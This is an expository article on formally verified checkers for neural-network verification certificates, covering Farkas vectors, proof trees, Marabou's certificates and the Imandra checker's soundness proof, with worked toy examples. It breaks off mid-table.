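# Formally verified checkers for neural network verification certificates

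## Why an UNSAT answer needs a certificate and a checker

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods that uses mathematical proof to determine whether a trained network can produce a forbidden output for any input in a given region. Its oldest benchmark is ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and relative speed of an intruding aircraft, and issues one of five advisories. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one property that the system's engineers wrote down: if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Testing cannot prove this because there are far too many such situations to try.

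Neural network verifiers are large, heavily optimised programs, and like other large programs they contain mistakes. One remedy is for the verifier to emit a certificate, a record that lets a much simpler program, the checker, re-establish the answer without repeating the search. Users then have to trust the checker instead of the verifier. To justify that trust, a formally verified checker comes with a computer-checked mathematical proof that whatever it accepts is true.

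### What a verifier decides

A neuron in the networks at issue computes a weighted sum b of earlier values and outputs f = ReLU(b). ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns b if b is positive and 0 otherwise. In the first case the neuron is active, in the other inactive. A verifier gives every b, every f, every input and every output its own variable. The weighted sums then become linear equations, while the input region and the forbidden outputs become bounds on variables. The result is a query:

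Ax = 0,  l ≤ x ≤ u,  fᵢ = ReLU(bᵢ) for every neuron i

Here x lists all the variables, and each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one equation. A constant, such as a neuron's bias, becomes an extra variable whose lower and upper bounds are equal. The query describes a violation of the property, so SAT means that a violating input exists, and UNSAT means that the property holds.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons in a row. Its equations are b₁ = x₁ − x₂, b₂ = −2f₁ and y = f₂, where fᵢ = max(0, bᵢ). No input with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1 gives an output y between 0.25 and 0.5. This is because x₁ − x₂ is at least 1, so b₂ is at most −2 and the output is always 0. A person can see this at once, but cannot do the same for an ACAS Xu network, which has 300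 neurons.

Only the ReLU constraints are not linear, and an auxiliary variable a = f − b lets us write most of each one in linear form. The constraint f = ReLU(b) holds exactly when f ≥ 0, a ≥ 0 and at least one of the two is 0. (If a = 0, then b = f ≥ 0, and if f = 0, then b = −a ≤ 0.) So the equation f − b − a = 0 and the two bounds can join the linear part of the query. The only nonlinear part left is the condition that either a = 0, when the neuron is active, or f = 0, when it is inactive.

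A complete verifier answers every query with SAT or UNSAT, given enough time and memory. A common design starts by ignoring the ReLU constraints and passing the linear part of the query to a linear programming solver. If the linear part has no solution, the query is UNSAT. If the solver finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLU constraints, the query is SAT. Otherwise the verifier makes a case split on a neuron, dividing the query into one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, and repeats the process on each. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that always avoids this growth.

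### One answer anyone can check, and one nobody can

When a verifier answers SAT, it also gives a violating input, and anyone can run the network on that input and check the output. If the output is forbidden, the violation is real, even if the verifier has bugs.

An UNSAT answer is a claim about every input in the region, so it comes with no single input to run as a check, and even a million test runs without a counterexample would not prove it. The answer can be false in at least two ways. The verifier may have a bug, such as losing half of a case split. Rounding errors may also have led it to the wrong result, since the search manipulates many equations in floating-point arithmetic, the fast, fixed-precision arithmetic of ordinary processors.

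SAT answers to an NP-complete problem always have short evidence. If UNSAT answers always did too, NP would equal coNP, as Isac and colleagues point out, and whether it does is a major open problem. Certificates for UNSAT can therefore be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the size of certificates from Marabou, the verifier that Isac and colleagues extended, depends heavily on the number of case splits.

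For now, the field mostly relies on comparing verifiers' answers to find errors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the rules of the annual contest. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but someone has to discover the error, and usually nobody knows the right answer beforehand. When tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must prove it. The organisers run its input through ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and compare the output with the original specification. If the violation is genuine, the tools that answered UNSAT lose points. If no tool produces a valid violation, the UNSAT claim stands. The organisers did not request certificates for UNSAT answers in 2026, and their report calls requiring them "a longer term goal".

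On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, the tool ACT received full marks for answering UNSAT on all 200 queries. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did so on 123, and no tool found a violation. The scores can't show whether ACT is better at such networks or some of its UNSAT answers are wrong. Wrong answers are especially hard to detect here because the benchmark's proposers had removed the queries where a standard attack finds a violation. They warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

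SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden violations, provides similar evidence. α,β-CROWN found 45 violations and Vibecheck found 39. No other tool found more than 14, and the other tools' counts add up to 34, so without those two entrants at least eleven violations would have gone unnoticed. A false UNSAT answer on any of those queries would then have earned 10 points.

The competition does not show how often UNSAT claims are false either, because Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results together with missing counterexamples. The tool with by far the highest count, 955, had a bug that made its counterexamples invalid, as its developer explains.

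Reading the verifier's source code is a poor substitute for checking a certificate. Vibecheck's developers directed a coding agent, Claude Code, which wrote the verifier over two months. Vibecheck took second place in the competition and incurred no penalties in the main track. Still, if few people have read a verifier closely, it helps to have evidence whose value does not depend on who or what wrote the program.

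### The Farkas lemma

For the linear part of a query, a classical result supplies such evidence in compact form. Choose one multiplier for each equation in Ax = 0, collect the multipliers in a vector w, and add up the equations with these weights. The sum is a single equation c·x = 0, where c = wᵀA. The largest value that its left-hand side can take within the bounds is easy to compute. Take the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one:

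M(w) = Σ cⱼuⱼ (over all j with cⱼ > 0) + Σ cⱼlⱼ (over all j with cⱼ < 0)

If M(w) is negative, the left-hand side can never reach 0, and the equations contradict the bounds. The Farkas lemma adds that this method never misses. Provided that no variable has a lower bound above its own upper bound, exactly one of two things is true: either some x satisfies Ax = 0 and l ≤ x ≤ u, or some w has M(w) < 0. Such a w is a Farkas vector. (If a variable's own bounds do conflict, naming the variable is evidence enough.)

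A checker needs only the easy direction, that a Farkas vector rules out every solution. The proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose some x satisfies Ax = 0 and l ≤ x ≤ u. Then c·x = wᵀ(Ax) = 0.
2. Each cⱼxⱼ is at most cⱼuⱼ if cⱼ > 0 and at most cⱼlⱼ if cⱼ < 0, so c·x ≤ M(w) < 0.
3. Together these give 0 < 0, so there is no such x.

The other direction, that a Farkas vector exists whenever the linear part has no solution, takes more work to prove, but soundness does not depend on it. If a verifier fails to find a vector or emits a wrong one, the checker rejects the certificate, so no false UNSAT answer is accepted.

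Verifiers built on the Simplex algorithm, a standard method of linear programming, can produce these vectors with almost no extra computation. Simplex works by adding multiples of equations to one another, so every equation it derives is a weighted sum of the original ones, and the verifier only has to store the weights. Isac and colleagues store two vectors per variable, one to justify its current upper bound and one to justify its lower bound. When the lower bound exceeds the upper, subtracting the second vector from the first gives the Farkas vector.

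### Proof trees

One Farkas vector refutes one linear problem, but a query with case splits contains many. The certificate is therefore a proof tree. Its inner nodes are the case splits, and each leaf holds a refutation of its linear problem. If neither half of a split has a solution, the query above them has none either, and so on up to the root.

In the toy example, with the auxiliary variables included, the linear equations are:

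(1) x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0
(2) −2f₁ − b₂ = 0
(3) f₂ − y = 0
(4) f₁ − b₁ − a₁ = 0
(5) f₂ − b₂ − a₂ = 0

A verifier that splits on neuron 1 and then, in the active case, on neuron 2 produces three leaves:

| Leaf | New bounds used | Farkas vector | Weighted sum | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 inactive | b₁ ≤ 0 | (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ | −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | f₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | f₂ − y | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
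| Both active | b₂ ≥ 0 | (−2, 1, 0, 2, 0) | −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ − 2a₁ | −4 + 2 − 0 − 0 = −2 |

The tree in Isac and colleagues has the same shape, but they add the equation f = b in the active case instead of using a. They also cap b₁ at 0.5. That cap would make equation (1) contradictory before any split, so it is better left out.

The last row uses only one fact about neuron 1, a₁ ≥ 0, which is true whether or not the neuron is active. Splitting on neuron 2 alone would have been enough and would have given two leaves instead of three, but a certificate includes any unnecessary splits made by the search that produced it.

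Real certificates also contain bound-tightening lemmas. If a verifier has established that f ≥ 1, the neuron must be active, so b ≥ 1. No weighted sum of equations yields this bound, because the linear part alone allows b to be anything up to f. The lemma records this step by specifying the rule used and including a Farkas vector to justify the bound it starts from.

### The checker that came with Marabou in 2022

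Isac and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou, and they knew of no earlier verifier that produced them. They also wrote a checker, which confirms that the root of the tree matches the query and then traverses the tree depth first, updating a list of equations and bounds. At each inner node, it checks that the children are the phases of a constraint in the query. It checks each lemma against a fixed list of permitted rules. At each leaf, it computes the weighted sum and tests whether its largest possible value is negative. The checker does no search, and it avoids division, which helps with numerical stability.

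Isac and colleagues tested Marabou's certificates on ACAS Xu, with four properties on each of 45 networks. Marabou answered UNSAT on 113 of the 180 queries. The certificates for these had over 1.46 million leaves, of which the checker rejected 77. Every leaf passed for 97 of the 113 queries. Isac and colleagues then gave the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that uses more reliable arithmetic, and it found all of them UNSAT, each in under 20 seconds. So Marabou's UNSAT answers were right even though some of its Farkas vectors were wrong. Producing certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving the queries.

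That result is encouraging for Marabou but is weaker evidence about the checker, because such a test reveals leaves the checker wrongly rejects but not those it wrongly accepts. The certificates also begin only after Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search, so the checker would miss any mistake made there.

In the slides for their 2022 conference talk, Isac and colleagues aimed for an "independent, trusted and simple" checker. The checker was simple, but its independence is more doubtful, since Cordeiro and colleagues describe it as a C++ program inside Marabou that computes in floating-point arithmetic. The 2022 paper could do little more than propose treating the checker as a trusted code base, because the lemma was proved on paper for real numbers, and nothing established that the C++ code, with its rounding, does what the lemma requires.

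A checker that uses floating-point arithmetic can accept an invalid certificate because of rounding errors. For example, the single equation x₁ − x₂ − x₃ = 0 has a solution when the bounds fix x₁ at 0.3, x₂ at 0.1 and x₃ at 0.2. In double-precision arithmetic, the left side evaluates to about −3 × 10⁻¹⁷ because the computer cannot store these decimals exactly. A checker that only tests whether the computed value is below zero would accept w = (1) as a Farkas vector and confirm a false UNSAT. Requiring the value to be below a small negative threshold prevents this error, but someone must then prove that the threshold is larger in magnitude than any rounding error that can build up over a large network.

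### What has to be right

The trusted base of an answer is everything that must be right for the answer to mean what its user thinks it means. For an UNSAT answer without a certificate, it includes the whole verifier and any solver the verifier calls. With a certificate, the user must trust the checker instead of the search, but must still trust the compiler, the hardware, and every step that turned the original network and property into the query.

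Exact arithmetic removes rounding from that list. A checker that uses fractions of unbounded size computes 3/10 − 1/10 − 2/10 as 0, which is not negative, and rejects the bogus vector above. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact arithmetic to check certificates from solvers that nobody needs to trust. Exact arithmetic is slower, since the fractions can grow long.

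Exact arithmetic does not prevent ordinary bugs. A checker could add fractions correctly and still skip a branch of the tree. Ruling out such bugs requires a proof about the checker itself, written in a theorem prover. People write definitions and proofs in a formal language, and the prover accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In some provers, including Isabelle/HOL and Lean, every theorem must pass through a small core program called the kernel, so a bug elsewhere in the prover cannot produce a false theorem.

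Developers can write the checker in a theorem prover's language and prove once that it accepts only certificates of UNSAT queries. Alternatively, they can use proof reconstruction, in which the prover replays each certificate step as a logical inference of its own. With either method, the trusted base includes the prover and the formal statement of what UNSAT means, which people have to read and judge. If that statement describes a network that computes with real numbers, the theorem does not automatically cover the floating-point network that runs in practice.

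For Marabou's certificates, the first route began with a prototype in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023). *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) continued this work, replacing the C++ checker with one written in Imandra, a theorem prover whose programs can do exact arithmetic.

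## The Imandra checker for Marabou certificates

Imandra is both a functional programming language and a theorem prover. According to *CheckINN* (Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022), Imandra's developers first designed it to verify and simulate financial infrastructure. The paper presents an Imandra library for representing neural networks. Several of the same people later used Imandra to replace Marabou's C++ checker.

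### One language for programs and proofs

Imandra programs use a subset of OCaml, a general-purpose functional language. Functions in this style compute new values and leave the old ones unchanged, so the same arguments always give the same result. This makes it much easier to prove things about them. A theorem in Imandra is an expression that returns true or false, and the prover has to show that it returns true for every value of its variables. For example, one early lemma in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* states that multiplying one of two lists of numbers by a constant multiplies their dot product (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) by the same constant.

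Users seldom write out every step of a proof, because Imandra tries simplification, rewriting, generalisation and induction automatically, using a method that Robert Boyer and J Moore developed in the 1970s. If these fail, the user can state an intermediate lemma or name the lemma to apply next. If a conjecture is false, Imandra may find a counterexample. According to Imandra's documentation, users can run these counterexamples through the program under study, so a failed proof about a checker may produce an input that the checker handles incorrectly.

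Verifying the C++ checker instead would have required modeling its code in a prover's language, proving the model correct, and then arguing separately that the code matches the model. In Imandra, the function proved correct is also the function that runs. Imandra's exact arithmetic comes from Zarith, an OCaml library for numbers of unlimited size.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) published the checker's code as *Imarabou*. They tell users to run it on particular certificates in Imandra's program mode, which executes code. Logic mode is for reasoning about the checking algorithm in general. Checking a certificate is therefore ordinary computation and doesn't require proving a new theorem.

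Imandra can also translate the checker into plain OCaml, which a standard compiler can optimise. The translated program keeps the exact arithmetic, but its users must also trust the translation and the compiler.

The method does not depend on Imandra. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* lists Isabelle/HOL, ACL2, Lean, PVS and Rocq as other provers that could be used. Its case for Imandra is based mainly on the amount of proof automation, and the paper acknowledges that this case is anecdotal. One author works for Imandra Inc. and the company sponsored another's doctorate, so they have a stake in the product.

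### From prototype to verified program

The same six people wrote all three papers on the checker. The earliest, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, came out in October 2023 and describes a prototype that adapts the C++ algorithm and reads a certificate from a JSON file. Each node of the proof tree carries a list of bound-tightening lemmas, and users can choose whether the program checks these lemmas or accepts them unchecked. In the active branch of a case split, the program adds the equation f = b to the matrix as a new row.

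The team tried storing vectors as sparse maps and as plain lists. A sparse map stores entries under their positions, so looking up a single entry is quick. A list is slower to search, but Imandra already had verified functions and known properties for lists. The team therefore concentrated its proof work on lists, even though the programmer then has to handle possible mismatches in length. By the time of the paper, the team had specified what a correct leaf test should guarantee but had proved only some of the linear algebra needed to show that the test meets that specification. The prototype used exact arithmetic but was not yet a formally verified checker.

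Seven months later, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) presented Imarabou, a version with what they called a certified core, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*. They restated the Farkas lemma in terms of polynomials, then proved in Imandra that the leaf test is sound. They also proved several facts about the tree above the leaves but left a proof about the entire program for later.

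*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Interactive Theorem Proving, 2025) gives a soundness theorem for the whole tree-checking algorithm, though the theorem does not cover bound-tightening lemmas. The paper also adds the auxiliary variable *a* to the query for each neuron, so the active branch does not need a new equation. This increases the query for the same toy network from seven variables and three equations in the 2024 preprint to nine variables and five equations. However, every node of the tree now uses the same matrix and only the bounds change, which makes splits easier to reason about.

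### A query that needs a split

A network with one input x and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how the 2025 checker works. The neurons' weighted sums are b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, and their outputs are f₁ and f₂. The network's output is y = f₁ + f₂ = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The query requires x to be between −1 and 1 and y to be between 1.5 and 2. It is UNSAT because |x| can't exceed 1 for those inputs.

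With the auxiliary variables, the equations are:

(1) x − b₁ = 0
(2) −x − b₂ = 0
(3) f₁ − b₁ − a₁ = 0
(4) f₂ − b₂ − a₂ = 0
(5) f₁ + f₂ − y = 0

The bounds are −1 to 1 for x, b₁ and b₂; 0 to 1 for f₁, f₂, a₁ and a₂; and 1.5 to 2 for y. The property gives the bounds on x and y, and the others come from propagating the input bounds forward through the network.

If we ignore the ReLU constraints, x = b₁ = b₂ = 0, f₁ = f₂ = a₁ = a₂ = 0.75 and y = 1.5 satisfies all five equations and every bound. It violates the ReLU constraints because ReLU(0) is 0, not 0.75. The linear part of the query therefore has a solution, so no Farkas vector can refute it. The certificate needs at least one case split, and splitting on neuron 1 is enough.

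(The example in the 2025 paper is less helpful here because its tree contains a split that it does not need. Its output is y = 2f₂ − f₁, with f₂ at most 1 and f₁ at least 0. This keeps y at or below 2, while the query asks for y between 4 and 5. One equation and the starting bounds already contradict each other.)

### The query and the certificate as data

The checker stores the query as a matrix, a list of lower bounds, a list of upper bounds and a list of ReLU constraints. It identifies variables by their positions, counting from 0. If the variables are ordered x, b₁, b₂, f₁, f₂, a₁, a₂, y, the constraint for neuron 1 is Relu (1, 3, 5), which gives the positions of b₁, f₁ and a₁. The constraint for neuron 2 is Relu (2, 4, 6).

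A proof tree is either a leaf, which holds a list of numbers, or a node, which holds a split and two smaller trees. The whole certificate for the example fits on three lines:

```
Node (Relu (1, 3, 5),
      Leaf [0; 0; 0; 0; 1],
      Leaf [1; 1; -1; -1; 1])
```

Neuron 1 is inactive in the left leaf and active in the right leaf. Each leaf has five numbers, one for each equation.

Defining the tree as a data type rules out some malformed certificates before any checking begins, such as those with a node missing a child or a leaf without a list of numbers. The program still has to test whether the numbers in a leaf refute anything and whether each split makes sense for the query.

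The type also allows a split on a single variable, specified by the variable's position i and a number k. The split divides the query into one part where the variable is at most k and another where it is at least k.

### How the checker handles a node

The main function is recursive and takes the matrix, the current bounds, the constraints and a tree. If the tree is a leaf, the function runs the leaf test. If it is a node, the function does the following:

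1. Test whether the split is legitimate for this query.
2. Compute new lists of bounds for the left and right branches.
3. Run the same function on the left subtree with the left bounds, and on the right subtree with the right bounds.
4. Return true only if the split and both subtrees pass.

The Imandra program gives each branch its own lists of bounds, so it doesn't have to undo any changes before it moves from the left branch to the right. A checker that keeps one shared list does. If it fails to undo a change, the right branch will start with a bound that doesn't apply there, and the checker may accept a bad certificate.

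In the example, the split on neuron 1 changes the bounds of three variables:

| Variable | Before the split | Left branch: neuron 1 inactive | Right branch: neuron 1 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| f₁ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| a₁ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0 |

The code in the 2025 paper computes these bounds, but one lemma in the text differs. As printed, the lemma sets the upper bound of b to 0 in the active branch and leaves the lower bound unchanged. This would be a serious error in a checker, because the two branches would no longer cover all the solutions and the checker could miss a violation. With x = 0.5, for instance, b₁ is 0.5, which neither branch would allow. The proof printed below the lemma uses the same bounds as the code, so this looks like a slip in the text.

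The code overwrites the old bounds without comparing them with the new ones. If an earlier step had established that b₁ is at least 0.5, a split on neuron 1 would reset the lower bound to 0 in the active branch. With this looser bound, the checker might reject a leaf that it could have accepted. But every solution with b₁ at least 0.5 also has b₁ at least 0, so the reset loses no solutions and cannot make the checker accept a leaf that it should reject.

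### Why the split has to match a constraint

To test whether a ReLU split is legitimate, the checker looks for the split's triple of positions in the query's list of constraints. The slides for *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* show this as a test of list membership.

Without this lookup, a certificate could refute a query that has a solution. Suppose we change the example so that the forbidden outputs run from 0.5 to 2. The query is now SAT, because x = 0.5 gives y = 0.5. Consider a certificate that starts with the split Relu (1, 4, 6), which combines b₁ from neuron 1 with f₂ and a₂ from neuron 2. Its branches are:

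- b₁ ≤ 0 and f₂ = 0. In the real network, f₂ = 0 means that x is at least 0, and b₁ ≤ 0 means that x is at most 0, so only x = 0 remains.
- b₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ = 0. Here b₁ ≥ 0 means that x is at least 0. Since a₂ = ReLU(−x) + x = ReLU(x), the condition a₂ = 0 means that x is at most 0, and again only x = 0 remains.

The bogus split excludes every input except 0, where the output is 0. If the certificate then makes a proper split on neuron 1 in each branch, the linear equations force y to be 0 in all four leaves. This contradicts y ≥ 0.5, so each leaf has a valid Farkas vector. A checker that only tested the leaves would accept the certificate and confirm a false UNSAT. The Imandra checker rejects it at the root because Relu (1, 4, 6) isn't in the list.

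A single-variable split doesn't need a lookup. Any number is either at most k or at least k, so the two branches cover every case for any i and k in the certificate. A poor choice of k can make the tree useless without excluding any solutions.

### The leaf test

At a leaf, the checker has the original equations, the current bounds and a Farkas vector from Marabou. It first rewrites the equations and bounds as linear polynomials. Each polynomial is a list of coefficients with the constant first, and has a label for whether it must equal 0 or be at least 0. Each row of the matrix becomes a polynomial that equals 0. The bound f₂ ≤ 1 becomes 1 − f₂ ≥ 0, and y ≥ 1.5 becomes y − 1.5 ≥ 0. For the example, this gives 5 equations and 16 inequalities, two for each of the eight variables.

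The matrix and bounds are rewritten as polynomials to make the proof easier. Existing proofs of the Farkas lemma in matrix form rely on another prover's large matrix libraries, and the team found polynomials easier for Imandra's automation to handle. The rewriting required an additional proof that if the polynomial system has no solution, neither do the original matrix and bounds.

The checker then uses the Farkas vector to form the weighted sum c·x, where x is now the list of all variables. To get rid of the variables, the checker adds a suitable multiple of one bound for each of them:

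- If cⱼ is positive, it adds cⱼ(uⱼ − xⱼ), which uses the upper bound.
- If cⱼ is negative, it adds −cⱼ(xⱼ − lⱼ), which uses the lower bound.

In both cases the multiplier is positive and the terms in xⱼ cancel, leaving only a constant. The leaf passes if all the coefficients are 0 and the constant is negative.

In the left leaf, the vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) selects equation (5), which gives f₁ + f₂ − y. The right leaf takes more work. Adding equations (1) and (2) removes x and gives −b₁ − b₂. Subtracting equations (3) and (4) removes b₁ and b₂, and adding equation (5) removes f₁ and f₂. That leaves a₁ + a₂ − y. The rest of the calculation is the same for both leaves:

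| | Left leaf: neuron 1 inactive | Right leaf: neuron 1 active |
|---|---|---|
| Farkas vector | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, −1, −1, 1) |
| Weighted sum of the equations | f₁ + f₂ − y | a₁ + a₂ − y |
| Polynomials added from the bounds | (0 − f₁) + (1 − f₂) + (y − 1.5) | (0 − a₁) + (1 − a₂) + (y − 1.5) |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both totals are negative, so both leaves pass. The split is in the list of constraints, and the checker returns true.

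The total is M(w), the largest possible value of the weighted sum. The 2023 prototype computed this number directly and tested whether it was negative. The polynomial version tests the same thing in a form that is easier to connect to the Farkas lemma. Marabou doesn't have to provide anything new, because the checker works out the multipliers for the bounds from the signs in the weighted sum. Desmartin and colleagues already included this conversion in their 2024 preprint.

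The constant must be strictly negative. If the forbidden outputs ran from 1 to 2, the total in the left leaf would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the checker would correctly reject the leaf, since x = −1 gives y = 1, which is a real violation. Exact arithmetic matters most in such borderline cases.

### When the checker rejects a certificate

If the right leaf also uses the left leaf's vector, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), the weighted sum is again f₁ + f₂ − y. But neuron 1 is active in this branch, so f₁ can be as large as 1, and the total can reach 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. Since this is positive, the checker rejects the leaf and therefore the whole tree. The branch and the query are still UNSAT, but this vector doesn't prove it.

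The vector from the right leaf fails in the left leaf for a similar reason. It works only if a₁ is 0, but a₁ can be as large as 1 when neuron 1 is inactive, so the total is again 0.5. The order of the leaves matters because the checker always treats the left subtree as the inactive case and the right subtree as the active case. If a program wrote the same two leaves in the opposite order, the checker would reject both, even though the certificate contains the right numbers.

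The slides for *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* give the vector (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) for the active leaf of their toy network. The checker would reject this vector, because with the matrix on the same slide, the weighted sum can be as large as 10. The −2 appears to be one place too far to the left, where it multiplies the ReLU equation of neuron 1, although the tree splits on neuron 2. With (0, 0, 1, 0, −2), the largest value is −2 and the leaf passes. The mistake probably has no bearing on the software, but it shows how easily a person can overlook an error that the leaf test catches.

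A rejection can also help Marabou's developers. According to *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, the checker can identify the parts of the certificate that caused the failure, and these correspond to points in the search where Marabou did not produce a correct refutation.

The checker can't detect mistakes in the query. Both leaves of the example depend on bounds that aren't part of the property: the left leaf uses f₂ ≤ 1 and the right leaf uses a₂ ≤ 1. These bounds are correct, but the checker accepts them because they are part of the query. Suppose the forbidden outputs ran from 0.75 to 2 and an error in the forward calculation had capped f₁, f₂, a₁ and a₂ at 0.5. The same certificate would pass, with a total of 0 + 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 in each leaf. It would correctly refute the query, but the query would no longer describe the real network, which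 returns the forbidden output 0.8 for x = 0.8.

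## What the Imandra soundness theorem proves

When the Imandra checker accepts a proof tree, a machine-checked theorem guarantees that the query has no solution. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* gives the theorem for a matrix A, upper bounds u, lower bounds l, a list C of ReLU constraints, a proof tree T and a list of numbers x. In slightly shortened notation, it is:

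valid_proof(A, u, l, C, T) and well_formed_vector(A, x)  ⟹  unsat(A, u, l, C, x)

### The conclusion and the hypotheses

The conclusion states that a given x does not solve the query, because Ax is not 0, an entry of x lies outside its bounds, or x violates a ReLU constraint. The theorem holds for every x, so a single accepted tree rules out all solutions.

Imandra computes with fractions, but its soundness result also holds for real numbers that no fraction can express, such as √2. Once we fix each neuron as active or inactive, only linear equations and inequalities remain. If their coefficients and bounds are fractions and they have a real solution, they also have a solution made up entirely of fractions.

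The hypothesis well_formed_vector requires x to have the right length for the matrix. An Imandra list can have any length, but a list of three numbers, for example, can't assign values to all eight variables of a problem.

The other hypothesis, valid_proof, is a function that calls the tree-checking algorithm and adds structural checks, for example on the dimensions of the matrix. If the tree-checking function returns true but the list of upper bounds is one entry too short, the theorem doesn't apply and the answer isn't guaranteed to be correct.

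The proof also assumes that every ReLU split in the tree corresponds to a constraint in the query, and the checker tests this at every node.

The slides for *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* list three main components of the proof: the Farkas lemma, the translation of the query into polynomials, and the fact that ReLU splits lose no solutions. An induction over the tree then combines them.

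### The Farkas lemma for polynomials

At a leaf, the checker works with a system of linear polynomials:

p₁(x) = 0, …, p_K(x) = 0,  q₁(x) ≥ 0, …, q_M(x) ≥ 0

The p's come from the rows of the matrix and the q's from the bounds. According to the polynomial Farkas lemma, this system has no solution exactly when there are multipliers c₁, …, c_K and non-negative multipliers d₁, …, d_M such that

c₁p₁(x) + … + c_K p_K(x) + d₁q₁(x) + … + d_M q_M(x) < 0 for every x.

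A linear polynomial is negative for every x only if all its coefficients are 0 and its constant is negative, because it takes every real value as a variable with a non-zero coefficient changes. The checker tests these two conditions, since it can't try every x.

The multipliers for the equations can have either sign, since any multiple of 0 is 0, but the multipliers for the inequalities can't be negative. For example, every x from 0 to 1 satisfies both x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0, yet multiplying both left-hand sides by −1 and adding them gives −x − (1 − x) = −1. A checker that allowed negative multipliers would therefore wrongly report that these inequalities have no solution.

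The team proved only the direction that soundness needs: if suitable multipliers exist, the system has no solution. The Imandra proof rests on two lemmas:

- **cert_is_neg:** a combination that passes the test has a negative value at every x.
- **solution_is_not_neg:** at a solution of the system, the combination has a value of at least 0. The equations contribute 0, and each inequality contributes a non-negative amount.

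A valid combination rules out any solution, because a solution would make the combination non-negative, and it is always negative. In the left leaf of the earlier example, the combination equals −0.5 for all values of the variables. Any assignment that satisfied the equations and bounds would make it at least 0, so no such assignment exists.

### Why polynomials were easier than matrices

The matrix proof of this direction, given earlier, takes three lines on paper, but one of them uses the identity (wᵀA)x = wᵀ(Ax). The left side combines the rows of A before multiplying by x, while the right side multiplies each row by x first. Both sides are the same double sum taken in a different order, and a formal proof must show that the order makes no difference for matrices of any size. Earlier proofs of the matrix version used Mathematical Components, a large library of formal mathematics for the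 Rocq prover.

Using polynomials avoids most of this work. A polynomial is a list of coefficients and a system is a list of polynomials, so the proof needs only simple facts about lists. For example, the value of a sum of two polynomials is the sum of their values, and scaling a polynomial scales its value. Each fact can be proved one list entry at a time, which suits Imandra's automatic induction. Earlier formalisations in other provers, including one in Isabelle/HOL, also used polynomials for the lemma.

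### From the matrix and bounds to polynomials

The team extended the result to the original matrix and bounds by proving that every solution of the linear part of the query also solves the polynomial system.

For soundness, the translation only has to preserve every solution of the original query. Omitting a bound would give the polynomial system extra solutions and make it harder to refute, but the checker would remain sound. Changing f₂ ≤ 1 to f₂ ≤ 0 could remove solutions of the original query, and the soundness proof would fail.

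Imandra proved the half about equations with little guidance, by induction on the number of rows in the matrix. The matrix and the polynomial system both store the equations row by row, so removing the matrix's first row removes the system's first equation and leaves the same problem with one fewer row.

The bounds were harder because the two versions organise them differently. To test whether x lies within its bounds, the program works down the lists from the front, comparing one entry at a time. To build the polynomial for a bound, it uses the variable's position. In the earlier example, the variables are x, b₁, b₂, f₁, f₂, a₁, a₂, y, and the bound f₂ ≤ 1 becomes this list, with the constant first:

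[1; 0; 0; 0; 0; −1; 0; 0; 0]

Suppose we remove the first variable, as an induction along the list would do. Then f₂ moves from position 4 to position 3, and the polynomial for its bound becomes a different list:

[1; 0; 0; 0; −1; 0; 0; 0]

The inductive hypothesis is about the second list, but the proof needs a result about the first. A person immediately sees that both lists represent 1 − f₂, but that interpretation isn't available to the prover, so someone has to supply lemmas that connect the lists.

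The translation and the Farkas lemma together prove that if the leaf test passes, the linear part of the query at that leaf has no solution. Adding the ReLU constraints can't create one, so the full query has no solution there either.

### Why splits lose no solutions

A case split is safe if every solution of the query lies within the bounds of at least one of its two branches. For a split on a single variable at a value k, this is easy to prove because every number is at most k or at least k.

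For a ReLU split, the proof uses two facts about the neuron: f = ReLU(b) and f − b − a = 0. They leave two possibilities. Either b < 0 and f = 0, or b ≥ 0 and a = 0. The proof then goes through the list of variables and confirms that each value fits the new bounds:

| Variable | If b < 0, the inactive branch | If b ≥ 0, the active branch |
|---|---|---|
| b | The new upper bound is 0, and b is below it | The new lower bound is 0, and b is at or above it |
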